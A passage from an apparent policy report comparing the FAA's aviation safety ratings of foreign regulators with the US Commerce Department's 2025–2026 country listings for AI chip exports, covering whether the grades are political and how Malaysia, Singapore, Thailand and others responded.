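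India has kept Category 1 since then. The FAA confirmed the rating in April 2023, after an audit in 2021 and several further reviews, and inspected the regulator again from 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA begins 5-day audit of DGCA's safety oversight system* (2026). The inspectors briefed senior Indian officials at the end of the visit, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). BIS listed five other countries in its November rule without any known comparable visit.

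### Who is on the list now

The FAA's ratings list of 18 April 2025, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), has 80 entries in Category 1 and four in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a joint authority for six Eastern Caribbean states. It was still the latest published list in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026). El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) reports that Mexico keeps its Category 1 rating for now but has 21 findings to correct before a decision in February 2027.

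About 95% of the entries on the FAA's list now pass, compared with a third of the authorities in the first assessments. The FAA has cited a similar figure as evidence that the program works, but the two groups are not the same. Since 2013 the FAA has removed countries from the list if they have had no flights or code-shares involving the United States for four years and little other contact with it. Bhaskara, writing for Bangalore Aviation, listed the 11 members of Category 2 on the day of India's downgrade. Three of them (India, the Philippines and Serbia) are now in Category 1, Bangladesh is still in Category 2, and the other seven are no longer on the list. Some of those may have improved before they dropped off.

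The aviation grades have little in common with the chip lists. China and Hong Kong are in Category 1, although BIS keeps China in its most restricted group. Bangladesh is in Category 2, but buyers there need no license for ordinary purchases of AI chips. The ratings can differ because a government that supervises pilots well may still be unwilling to keep chips from its own army.

### The three systems compared

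The table applies the six elements of a rating to IASA and to the two chip rules that came closest to grading countries.

| Element | IASA | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | FAA | BIS, after consulting other departments | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser |
| Published standard | ICAO standards and a public checklist | Two general reasons for the top tier, with no minimum to meet | "Higher-than-normal" or "unacceptable" risk of diversion, with no measure of either |
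| Evidence about the country | Usually a visit; report goes to the government | None published | None published |
| Grade | Category 1 or 2 | Three groups, without numbers | On the list or off it |
| Consequence | Flights to the US frozen at their current level | Quotas for the middle tier, near-total denial for the bottom | License for every shipment, except to American companies |
| Way to improve | Correct the findings and ask for a new assessment | Assurances could double a quota but not lead to the top tier | None stated |

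Both chip rules have a rater, a grade and a consequence, but they lack the part of the procedure that would let a government understand its grade and change it.

IASA is an imperfect model. Its two grades don't show how serious a country's deficiencies are, and in August 2014 India had the same grade as countries that may have had far more to fix. Grades can also become outdated because years can pass between visits, which is partly why the FAA drops inactive countries from the list.

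### Whose standard it is

India agreed to ICAO's standards when it joined the Chicago Convention. The FAA treats them as presumptively binding on every member. The Department of Transportation stressed in 2015 that the FAA tests foreign authorities against those standards, not its own regulations. A country can therefore pass with rules quite different from American ones.

The rights are also mutual, at least formally. Under the US model air services agreement, either government can ask for consultations about the other's safety standards, and can then restrict the other's airlines if the problem isn't corrected within a reasonable time. India could in principle restrict American airlines as the United States restricted Air India.

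No treaty obliges Malaysia or Brazil to keep AI chips from Chinese companies. The United States imposes these limits alone, and BIS has acknowledged the drawbacks of unilateral controls. BIS may therefore list a country whose government has broken no promise, whereas the FAA fails a country for not doing what it promised other governments. Malaysia, for example, can regard a data center for ByteDance as an ordinary foreign investment without contradicting any agreement it has signed.

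An agreed standard does not guarantee a neutral judge, though. In 2014 the FAA found that India did not meet ICAO's standards, five months after ICAO had declared its own two concerns about India resolved, and India could not appeal to ICAO under the procedure. The United States could do this because it controls access to its own airports. The international standard did give India a text to check each finding against.

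BIS could write such a text without a treaty. Most of the eight elements have an obvious counterpart for chips: a law against unauthorized re-export, an agency to enforce it, trained inspectors, licensing, checks on data centers and resellers, and prosecutions. US officials already have to consider a host country's export controls before approving a validated end user there. They could use a checklist to do this and share the results with that country's government.

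Such a grade would still not measure what BIS says it is rating. The FAA assesses whether a government can supervise its airlines, so having a busy airport does not lower Singapore's rating. BIS rates the risk of diversion, so a busy trading hub can get a poor rating however well its government cooperates.

### Whose loss it is

A country's bad aviation oversight endangers passengers on flights to the United States, but it endangers the country's own citizens more, because they fly with its airlines every day. India needed inspectors regardless of its FAA rating, so the downgrade pushed the government toward paying for something in its own interest, which it had been slow to do.

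With chips, the harm from weak enforcement falls mostly outside the country responsible for it. If a reseller in Kuala Lumpur sends servers to Shenzhen, China gains computing power and the United States loses some of its lead. Malaysia loses nothing directly and may even earn something from the trade. A Malaysian minister who hires 75 chip inspectors would be spending local money to protect an American advantage. Rewards or penalties from Washington therefore have to provide nearly all of the motive for enforcement, whereas the FAA can count on some public support in the countries it grades.

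The difference in harm also gives BIS a reason to act faster and disclose less than the FAA. Buyers can stockpile chips before a restriction takes effect, as Chinese companies did before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply, and a chip that reaches China can go on working there for years. The FAA can limit the danger to US routes by restricting flights, which airlines cannot stockpile during the final discussions. The evidence also differs. An inspector can find a staff shortage in an aviation authority's personnel files, but smugglers hide what they do, and the evidence against them may come from informants or intercepted messages.

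These are good reasons not to announce a listing months ahead, but weaker reasons to say nothing afterwards. The FAA can act first in an emergency, and BIS could likewise list a country immediately, then give its government a confidential report and a list of things to correct. The public would learn no more than it does from an FAA downgrade. BIS may have done some of this in private, but the November rule does not commit it to do so.

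Both systems restrict all of a country's companies based on a judgment about the country. Jet Airways could not add a flight to the United States in 2014 however well it maintained its aircraft, and a Malaysian university now needs a license for eight H100s however carefully it guards them. Both agencies also let trusted outsiders operate in a country they don't trust, but the FAA accepts outsiders from more countries. An airline under the FAA's freeze can lease planes and crews from a carrier in any Category 1 country if that carrier may fly to the United States, while BIS exempts only American companies for a data center in Malaysia.

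### Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand

Three of the five countries that BIS listed in November 2026 have also been in the FAA's Category 2. Indonesia was there from 2007 to 2016, Thailand from 2015 to 2025 and Malaysia from 2019 to 2022. All three had regained Category 1 before BIS listed them, though Thailand did so only 19 months earlier, after a long reform of its aviation authority. Indonesia no longer appears on the FAA's list.

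A general weakness in how these governments regulate could explain the overlap, but fast growth may be a better explanation. Pillsbury linked India's shortage of inspectors to the rapid expansion of its airlines, and Malaysia's data centers have been growing even faster. Neither explanation fits all the cases, though. BIS did not list India or the Philippines, which have both been in Category 2, but it did list Singapore and Brazil, which are in Category 1. With so few countries, the overlap could easily be a coincidence, and a poor aviation grade is no evidence that a government would let chips be diverted.

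## Are the grades political?

A grade is political in the strict sense if it follows an alliance, a commercial interest or a bargain when the rater's own stated standard would have given a different result. Governments often call bad grades political, sometimes meaning only that they dislike them. By the strict definition, the FAA's aviation grades do fairly well and the chip grades do worse, but BIS has published too little about several chip grades for anyone to be sure whether they are political.

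Outsiders rarely know what the stated standard would have given, because the FAA doesn't publish its reports and BIS has released no assessments of individual countries. They can still ask four questions:

1. Does the rater ever mark down its allies?
2. Do countries in the same position get the same grade?
3. Does the rater profit from the grade, or do companies from its own country?
4. Does the grade move when the two governments negotiate about something else?

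None of these alone settles whether a grade is political. American airlines gain whenever the FAA freezes a foreign competitor, even if that competitor's regulator really is short of inspectors. That gain gives the rater a motive, but it doesn't show that the grade was wrong.

The standard itself can also be political. In January 2025, BIS openly counted shared security interests among its reasons for the top tier, and in July 2026 it credited the United Arab Emirates with investing in the United States and helping in a war. When BIS rewards an ally under such a standard, it is following the standard. But in November 2026, BIS gave the risk of diversion as its only reason for listing five countries. If it chose them for other reasons, its explanation was untrue.

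### Mexico's complaint and Israel's downgrade

The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, after a review found several failures to meet international standards, and restored it to Category 1 in September 2023. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said that Mexico had been meeting the requirements and that the downgrade would help US airlines.

He was right about who stood to gain. Category 2 freezes the airlines of the country concerned but not their American competitors. Suppose that Mexican and US airlines each operate 100 flights a week between the two countries, and demand then grows by 20%. The Mexican airlines have to stay at 100, while the US airlines can go up to 140:

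100 ÷ 240 ≈ 42%

The Mexican share falls from 50% to 42% even if no passenger prefers an American airline. The drop was worse because traffic between the two countries was recovering quickly from the pandemic.

But some US airlines lost out too. Delta was a large shareholder in Aeroméxico and had to stop selling seats on Aeroméxico's flights under its own flight numbers. The FAA also sent experts to help the Mexican regulator correct its faults, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to protect American airlines from competition.

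A later dispute is better evidence. In 2025, the US Department of Transportation accused Mexico of treating American airlines unfairly at Mexico City's airports, and it canceled 13 routes that Mexican airlines flew or planned to fly to the United States. The dispute was openly commercial, but the FAA left Mexico in Category 1. The FAA has since given Mexico until February 2027 to correct 21 findings before it decides on the grade. If it had wanted a pretext for a downgrade, it could have used those findings immediately.

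Israel's rating is the clearest evidence against favoritism toward allies. The FAA put Israel in Category 2 in December 2008 and kept it there for nearly four years, so El Al could not expand its service to the United States. South Korea and Thailand, which both have defense treaties with the United States, were also in Category 2, South Korea for several months in 2001 and Thailand for almost ten years. China has the higher rating, Category 1.

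Two of the four entries now in Category 2, Russia and Venezuela, are US adversaries, but Russia's downgrade reflected a real safety problem. The FAA downgraded Russia in April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine. Western countries had required leasing companies to take back their aircraft, and Russia let its airlines keep flying hundreds of them without valid foreign safety certificates. The war led to this problem, but ICAO also raised a serious concern about it. The downgrade had little practical effect, since US airspace was already closed to Russian airlines.

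Venezuela's history is more awkward for the FAA. The agency downgraded the country in 1995, and Venezuelan officials came to see the restrictions as unfair and out of date. In February 2006, they threatened to bar Delta and Continental from flying to Venezuela and to cut back American Airlines' flights. The FAA restored Venezuela's Category 1 rating that April.

The threat may have directly raised Venezuela's grade, or it may only have prompted an overdue inspection of a country that had met the standard for some time. Either way, a country that could hurt American airlines got attention that a smaller one might not have.

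Politics can most easily affect the grades when the FAA decides which countries to inspect and when. Even if each inspection is honest, the program can be biased if the FAA inspects some countries often and leaves others alone.

### Allies in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule also placed many allies below the top tier. Of the European Union's 27 members, 16 were in the middle tier and one, Cyprus, was in the bottom tier. On the day the rule was announced, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič protested that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

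The rule's defenders could answer that BIS was grading countries on export enforcement and the risk of diversion, not on their friendship with Washington. This would explain why Poland, the Baltic states and Israel were missing from the top tier, and it would make the rule less political than its critics thought.

However, EU countries share much of the relevant law. A single EU regulation governs exports of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses, although national authorities enforce it. Enforcement could differ greatly between Germany and Poland, but BIS published no evidence that it did, such as the number of inspectors or prosecutions in each country.

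The EU is also a customs union, so a truck can drive from Berlin to Poland in little more than an hour without passing a customs post. If BIS believed that chips were likely to leak out through Poland, it had reason to worry about chips in Berlin as well, because no customs officers would have been at the border to check that the German buyer had kept its promise not to pass them on.

Alliances do not explain the list any better. Only 12 of the 31 other members of NATO were in the top tier, while Ireland, which is neutral and not a member, was one of the 18 countries in it. Harithas suggested that neutrality might have counted against Switzerland, but then it is hard to see why it did not count against Ireland. BIS did not explain the difference. It could have pointed to factors such as Ireland's close ties with American technology companies, which might fit its vague criterion of a suitable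 "ecosystem".

India and Israel are also friends of the United States that did not get a top grade. The Carnegie Endowment described India as a key Asian partner and warned that other nations might see the rule as coercive, or as a way to entrench American technology companies while ignoring everyone else's autonomy. Carnegie itself considered much of the rule's reasoning sound.

Patel and colleagues' charge of "regulatory capture" is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's opposition to the rule. BIS also offered universal status to companies based in any of the 18 allied countries, so it was not reserved for American companies.

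The evidence shows that BIS treated similar countries differently without explaining why, but not that it simply rewarded allies. The differences could reflect secret assessments, lobbying, haste or a mixture, and the Polish government had no way to tell which.

The end of the rule was more plainly political. In May 2025, BIS gave damaged relations with dozens of countries as one of its reasons for dropping the rule. Complaints from the graded countries thus helped end the grades, although none of those countries had to show that its export controls were better than BIS had thought. Mexico's president also complained about the FAA's grade, but Mexico stayed in Category 2 for more than two years.

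### Emirati money and the Trump family's company

The most serious charge concerns the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, members of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, now the president's special envoy, helped launch World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. It issues a stablecoin, a digital token that the company promises to exchange for one dollar.

In May 2025, World Liberty's leaders announced that MGX, the state-backed Emirati investment firm, would use this stablecoin to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. At an interest rate of 4%, for example, $2 billion earns:

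$2,000,000,000 × 0.04 = $80 million a year

Two weeks later, President Trump and the Emirati president presented their AI partnership in Abu Dhabi. The New York Times examined the two deals together in September 2025 and reported no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported an earlier and more direct connection: investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both G42 and MGX, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's inauguration. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this corruption and wanted the administration to reverse its decision on chips for the UAE.

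The White House denied any conflict of interest. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. World Liberty said that the transaction had nothing to do with chip policy and that neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in it.

If these reports are accurate, the president's family had a financial interest in good relations with the same Emirati officials who wanted the chips. That would be a conflict of interest even if it never influenced a decision. The chip deal also has other plausible explanations. G42 had already cut its ties with Huawei, and the Emiratis had plenty of energy and capital. In November 2025, the Commerce Department also approved the same number of chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia as for G42, though the reported stake in World Liberty was Emirati.

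The July 2026 upgrade better fits the charge that the grades are political. It applied only to the UAE, and BIS used it to promise favorable review for applications involving MGX, the firm that had used World Liberty's stablecoin. BIS gave public reasons for upgrading the country but has not shown why this investor deserved its own sentence in an export rule. There may be an honest reason, but Congress would need the internal records to find out whether there is one and who proposed the sentence.

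Aviation has stricter safeguards. FAA employees generally may not own shares in airlines, so an inspector's findings on Mexico should not affect the inspector's savings. The FAA would have kept an employee with a similar interest away from the decision, but the main criminal law on conflicts of interest does not apply to the president, so the public has to rely on disclosure and denials.

The US government has also taken a share of revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that such arrangements gave the government an incentive to grant licenses. In January 2026, the administration imposed a 25% tariff that covers H200s passing through the United States on their way to China.

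Moolenaar's argument is strong because the Treasury now collects more money when BIS approves more of these sales. The FAA earns no comparable income from putting a country in Category 1. BIS may still have had good security reasons for its new policy on H200s.

### The exemption for American companies

The day after the November 2026 rule came out, the Brazilian software association ABES complained that the rule's exemption for American companies would put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*). It also expected higher costs and more difficulty attracting investment. The journalist Queiroz called the exemption an American advantage.

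This is right about the rule's effect. Customers who need capacity soon will have a reason to choose an American company, because it does not have to wait for the US government's permission.

US companies that rent chips may also gain. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips were falling as the new rules took effect. The chief executive of Liquid Compute said that data centers in Asia were "trying to broker it into the US". When Chinese customers have to leave, the capacity they rented becomes available to others, and American AI developers can bargain for a lower price.

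The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market for computing power in Southeast Asia. She counts Chinese AI companies and the financiers of the region's data centers among the rule's losers. Nvidia may also lose some sales, but US cloud companies and their customers benefit, so the rule's commercial effects on American companies are mixed.

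BIS has a reasonable security argument for treating American companies differently, since it can punish them more easily. Carnegie explained in January 2025 that US officials wanted American cloud companies to keep Chinese users away from chips in third countries. According to Queiroz, the exemption also requires the companies to submit monthly reports on the equipment, its computing power, the quantities and everyone involved in the transaction.

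This argument explains why BIS trusts American companies, but not why it trusts only them. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, German and Japanese cloud companies could have earned universal status by meeting the same security conditions as American ones. BIS could have kept most of the security benefit by extending the November exemption to companies from allied countries that accept its inspections. The commercial charge is more credible because BIS did not do this, though that does not prove BIS aimed to help American companies.

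### Why Singapore and not the UAE?

BIS had better evidence for some of the five countries than for others. Megaspeed, the cloud company under criminal investigation in the United States, has its headquarters in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that the company channeled more than $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

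Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with no AI chips, which suggests that the chips never arrived or at least were never installed at the site. Three days before the new rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether chips had been re-exported and, if so, whether legally. This evidence is about particular places and supports a concern about diversion in three of the five countries.

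Three governments have also shown that they are willing to investigate. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to become a hub for sending chips to China and would examine data centers more closely.

BIS upgraded the UAE in July for its export controls, its cooperation with US officials and its resident BIS export control officer. Singapore could point to the same merits, yet the two countries' grades moved in opposite directions within about four months.

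Ordinary companies in the UAE still need a license to buy AI servers, so the contrast with Singapore is less extreme than it sounds. But an Emirati ministry can buy them without a license, while a Singaporean ministry has to apply for one.

A difference in diversion risk could still justify this. Singapore may have more resellers and more server trade, and BIS may know of cases there that it cannot disclose. But the UAE is also a trading hub with close ties to China, and BIS did not claim that the risk there was lower than in Singapore. It did mention Emirati investment and help in the war against Iran. This country comparison gives more support than any other to the charge that bargaining and loyalty affect the grades.

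Two commentaries from the region make a somewhat different complaint. Chen (2026), in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone to protect its security interests in advanced chips, even at the expense of allies and partners. If so, the grades give alliances too little weight, which is the opposite of favoritism. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a similar case involving AI models. In June 2026, the US government required licenses for foreign users of one American developer's two most advanced models, and users in allied countries lost access without warning.

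Okun and Viterale (2026) write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to belong to both the American and the Chinese technology systems, and that this is getting harder. For these companies, risk is difficult to separate from loyalty. A data center that rents chips to Chinese AI developers gives them computing power that the US wants to keep from them, so BIS can treat the relationship itself as the risk. But a company that loses access to chips for having Chinese customers will understandably feel that it has been told to choose a side.

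### Why Brazil?

The case is weakest against Brazil, which Lucas notes is the only Latin American country on the list. Queiroz found that the rule names no Brazilian company involved in diversion and gives no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil, so he calls the listing preventive.

The columnist Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, and The Brazilian Report both attribute Washington's interest to the data center planned for TikTok at Pecém. Souza argues that the rule is aimed at the computing services Brazil wants to sell abroad.

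Banks were reconsidering a $1.2 billion loan for ByteDance's plans at Pecém because of the license requirement that came with the listing, although construction continued, according to InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026). This fits the theory that BIS had Pecém in mind, but banks would also worry about a data center that might not get its chips if BIS had listed Brazil for some other reason.

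If a TikTok data center is enough to put a country on the list, BIS has not applied the test evenly. TikTok also uses data centers in Ireland and Norway, and ordinary buyers in both countries can get chips without a license. But TikTok's European sites mainly store and process data about European users, while Pecém may be meant to hold many more AI chips for customers elsewhere. BIS could have explained such a difference briefly, but it did not.

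Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026), published a day after the rule's release, reports that the Brazilian government was still assessing the effects. So far, the critics have shown that BIS gave no evidence for listing Brazil, but not what its real reason was.

### Who wrote the rule, and when

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the November rule, which raises further doubts about its neutrality. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

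BIS runs the inspections abroad and reads the license applications, so it should know the most about diversion. The National Security Council works directly for the president, and the Treasury led trade talks with China in 2025. Their role here is as if the White House had written an FAA downgrade and asked the FAA to publish it. A country that received such a grade would reasonably wonder whether the inspectors agreed with it. The Council and the Treasury could still have used BIS's data and reached a sound conclusion, and controls on remote access are a matter of national security in any case.

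The administration also released the rule at a sensitive time, on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet President Xi Jinping three days later. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. It adds that the Commerce Department was under pressure to show that it was cracking down, after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress.

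These accounts make it likely that politics influenced the rule's timing, but they give little evidence about why Brazil is on the list and India is not. A government could rush out a rule before a summit and still choose the countries based on honest intelligence reports.

The November rule goes against what would normally be Trump's own financial interest as an Nvidia shareholder, because it restricts the company's chip sales. A headline in The Straits Times put the value of his stake at up to $62 million before the departure of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

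### Which charges the evidence supports

The charge that the FAA protects American airlines is weak. US airlines gained from Mexico's downgrade, but the agency has downgraded close allies, passed China and kept Mexico in Category 1 during a commercial dispute. The FAA could still show favoritism when it chooses which countries to inspect, and Venezuela's case is a reason to look into that.

Europeans were right to complain that the AI Diffusion Rule treated countries differently without explaining why. But the rule's top tier left out too many allies to support the claim that BIS graded countries by alliance.

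The case that grades were bargained over is strongest for the UAE, because BIS itself listed investment and wartime help among its reasons. The reported business ties add a serious conflict of interest, but there is no public proof that the UAE got chips or a better grade because of them. The November rule certainly gives American companies an advantage, one broader than security seems to require. Diversion is a credible reason for listing Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, even though BIS treated the UAE more generously. BIS has not published enough for anyone to judge whether the grades for Thailand and, above all, Brazil follow its stated standard.

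## Do poor grades make countries change?

Several countries that the FAA put in Category 2 rebuilt their aviation oversight and regained Category 1, though some needed about a decade. The chip grades are too new for a comparable record. Malaysia and Singapore have acted against chip smuggling, but they started before BIS listed them, and since then Malaysia has acted fastest when the US government named particular companies.

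### Thailand's decade in Category 2

In early 2015, auditors from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, found that Thailand's regulator was certifying airlines without properly checking that they could operate safely. The number of airlines had grown quickly during a boom in cheap flights, and the regulator had too few qualified inspectors to keep up. It also ran many of the country's regional airports, so it was partly supervising itself. ICAO published a "significant safety concern" in June.

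Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights that spring, which hurt carriers that had already sold tickets for new routes. The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 later that year, on 1 December 2015.

By then the Thai government had broken up the old department. In October it created a separate regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, and left the airports to another body. The new authority had to examine every airline that flew abroad as if it were applying for the first time, and it hired experts from the British regulator's consulting arm to help. In September 2017 it barred about a dozen airlines from international flights because they had not finished the process. ICAO withdrew its concern the next month.

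The FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until April 2025, partly because ICAO's concern covered only the certification of airlines, while the FAA tests all eight elements of a government's oversight, including its laws and staff training. During this period, the pandemic also stopped most air travel for two years and pushed Thai Airways into a court-supervised restructuring.

Thailand also had little to gain from hurrying. Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States in October 2015, weeks before the downgrade, so the FAA had no Thai flights to freeze. ICAO's concern threatened busy routes to Japan, South Korea and China. Thailand resolved that concern in 28 months but took 112 months to regain its FAA grade. The two tasks differed in size, but the difference in time is what one would expect if governments first fix the problems that cost their airlines money.

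### How long repairs take, and whether flying gets safer

These nine cases show how much the time in Category 2 varies:

| Country | In Category 2 | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | August to December 2001 | 4 months |
| India | January 2014 to April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 to September 2023 | 2 years 4 months |
| Malaysia | November 2019 to October 2022 | 3 years |
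| Israel | December 2008 to November 2012 | 4 years |
| Philippines | January 2008 to April 2014 | 6 years |
| Indonesia | April 2007 to August 2016 | 9 years |
| Thailand | December 2015 to April 2025 | 9 years |
| Venezuela (first downgrade) | 1995 to April 2006 | about 11 years |

The median is four years, but it covers only countries that recovered. A full count would show slower recovery, because it would include Bangladesh, which has been in Category 2 since at least January 2014.

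The three fastest countries all had airlines with valuable American routes, whereas Indonesia and Thailand had no such routes to protect. The Philippines was an exception, taking six years even though Philippine Airlines depended heavily on flights to the United States. A strong motive evidently helps, but a government also needs money, staff and a legislature willing to pass the laws.

It is much harder to establish whether passengers become safer, because fatal crashes are so rare. If a country's airlines make 400,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per four million flights, they will have a fatal accident about once a decade. If better oversight halved that risk, it would take many decades of records to detect the change.

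Single accidents are a poor guide too. Two years after Indonesia regained Category 1, a Lion Air crash killed 189 people, and a Sriwijaya Air crash killed 62 in 2021. Investigators traced the first crash largely to a design flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX, which Indonesian inspectors could not have fixed, though they also found faults in the airline's maintenance. The FAA can show that governments hired inspectors, rewrote laws and recertified airlines, which is good evidence of better oversight and indirect evidence of safer flying.

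### Malaysia's permits and Singapore's fraud case

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to send high-performance AI chips of American origin out of the country or through it. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Ten days before Malaysia announced the rule, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests that this threat influenced Malaysia's decision, though it was probably not the only motive, since Malaysia was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs.

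The permit rule has a large gap. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and does not make data centers disclose who uses them. If 1,000 servers arrive and 400 leave without a permit, customs officers have no import record to show that any are missing. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia is stricter with its cloud partners there than the government is. It wants some information about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer.

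Singapore has gone further, charging three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused them of misleading the suppliers about where the servers would end up. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so prosecutors did not charge the men with breaking American rules. It can punish a buyer who lies to a supplier such as Dell, but an honest buyer who then rents the servers to a Chinese company may have broken no Singaporean law.

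The two governments could also have helped each other more. According to Teoh, Singapore's authorities said on 12 November 2026 that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Washington may have been protecting its own case, but a government that is supposed to stop diversion needs to know what the other government suspects.

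Malaysia's ministers seemed to contradict each other about whether their agencies were investigating chip diversion. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Four days later, the home minister said police had been looking into alleged chip diversion since April 2025, as Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports. He would not say whether they had found anything. The police may have been investigating other companies, but the statements probably did not reassure US officials.

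### The five governments after the November rule

Singapore responded first. The day after the announcement, its ministries said they were already talking to US officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS head Jeffrey Kessler on 17 November, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. They had also agreed to keep in touch about the investigations involving Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports.

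Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). The article also reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025 statistics, but only 1% of the chips were in use there. Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because sellers ship them directly to other destinations. The gap therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but it does mean that Singapore's government cannot inspect most of the chips that companies buy through the country.

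Malaysia told its data centers to comply with the US rules while it asked Washington for clarification on licensing and on services for third parties. Johari promised to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data center projects. He also said that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports that Malaysian companies also called for guidance on the American licensing process.

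Then the US added Megaspeed and six affiliated firms to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Malaysia reacted within days, and by 24 November it was urging data centers to cut ties with all seven (Goh, 2026, *US AI chip blacklist*). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes this as an order not to host the firms, lease capacity to them or do business with them. The seven names gave Malaysia something definite to ask of its data centers, which the listing of the country had not done.

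On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules without knowing who imported Nvidia's chips, and that it had asked Washington to "give us a list". The request was reasonable, because BIS will learn many buyers' names from license applications and from the reports that exporters must file on exempt American companies. But Malaysia could also collect the names itself by requiring permits for imports, as it already does for exports.

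The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Although this was mainly about factories rather than data centers, it shows that Malaysia will help police particular shipments and firms but won't choose between the United States and China.

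On 6 December, Anwar said talks with Washington were continuing and that two ministers would ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions affected them. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he had raised the matter with Wong and wanted Southeast Asian countries to take a common position. If four of the five listed countries negotiate together, they will have more influence, but they may also push harder for an exemption than for a better way to catch smugglers.

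The other governments had done less in public. Thailand promised to examine data centers more closely, and Brazil was assessing the effects. According to Ang, Indonesia was asking companies about the likely impact.

Lenders acted faster than any of the governments. Three days before the rule came out, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. Shares in YTL Power, whose data center arm is one of Nvidia's partners, had fallen by an eighth that week. Malaysia had approved RM95.8 billion of data center investment in the first half of 2026, 43.9% of all approved investment, so its government has a strong reason to satisfy Washington. The stalled loans also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, and most of the damage came before BIS had assigned any grades.

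### The size of the smuggling trade

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the most widely cited estimate, based on reported smuggling cases and other evidence about the market. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is more than 20 times the bottom, so the estimate cannot show whether smuggling rose or fell after a particular rule.

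The Financial Times used a different method a month later. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade, and found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. That figure is a minimum for a short period, so multiplying it by four would not give a reliable annual total.

American prosecutors have described several routes in detail:

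- In August 2025 they charged two people in California with sending chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia.
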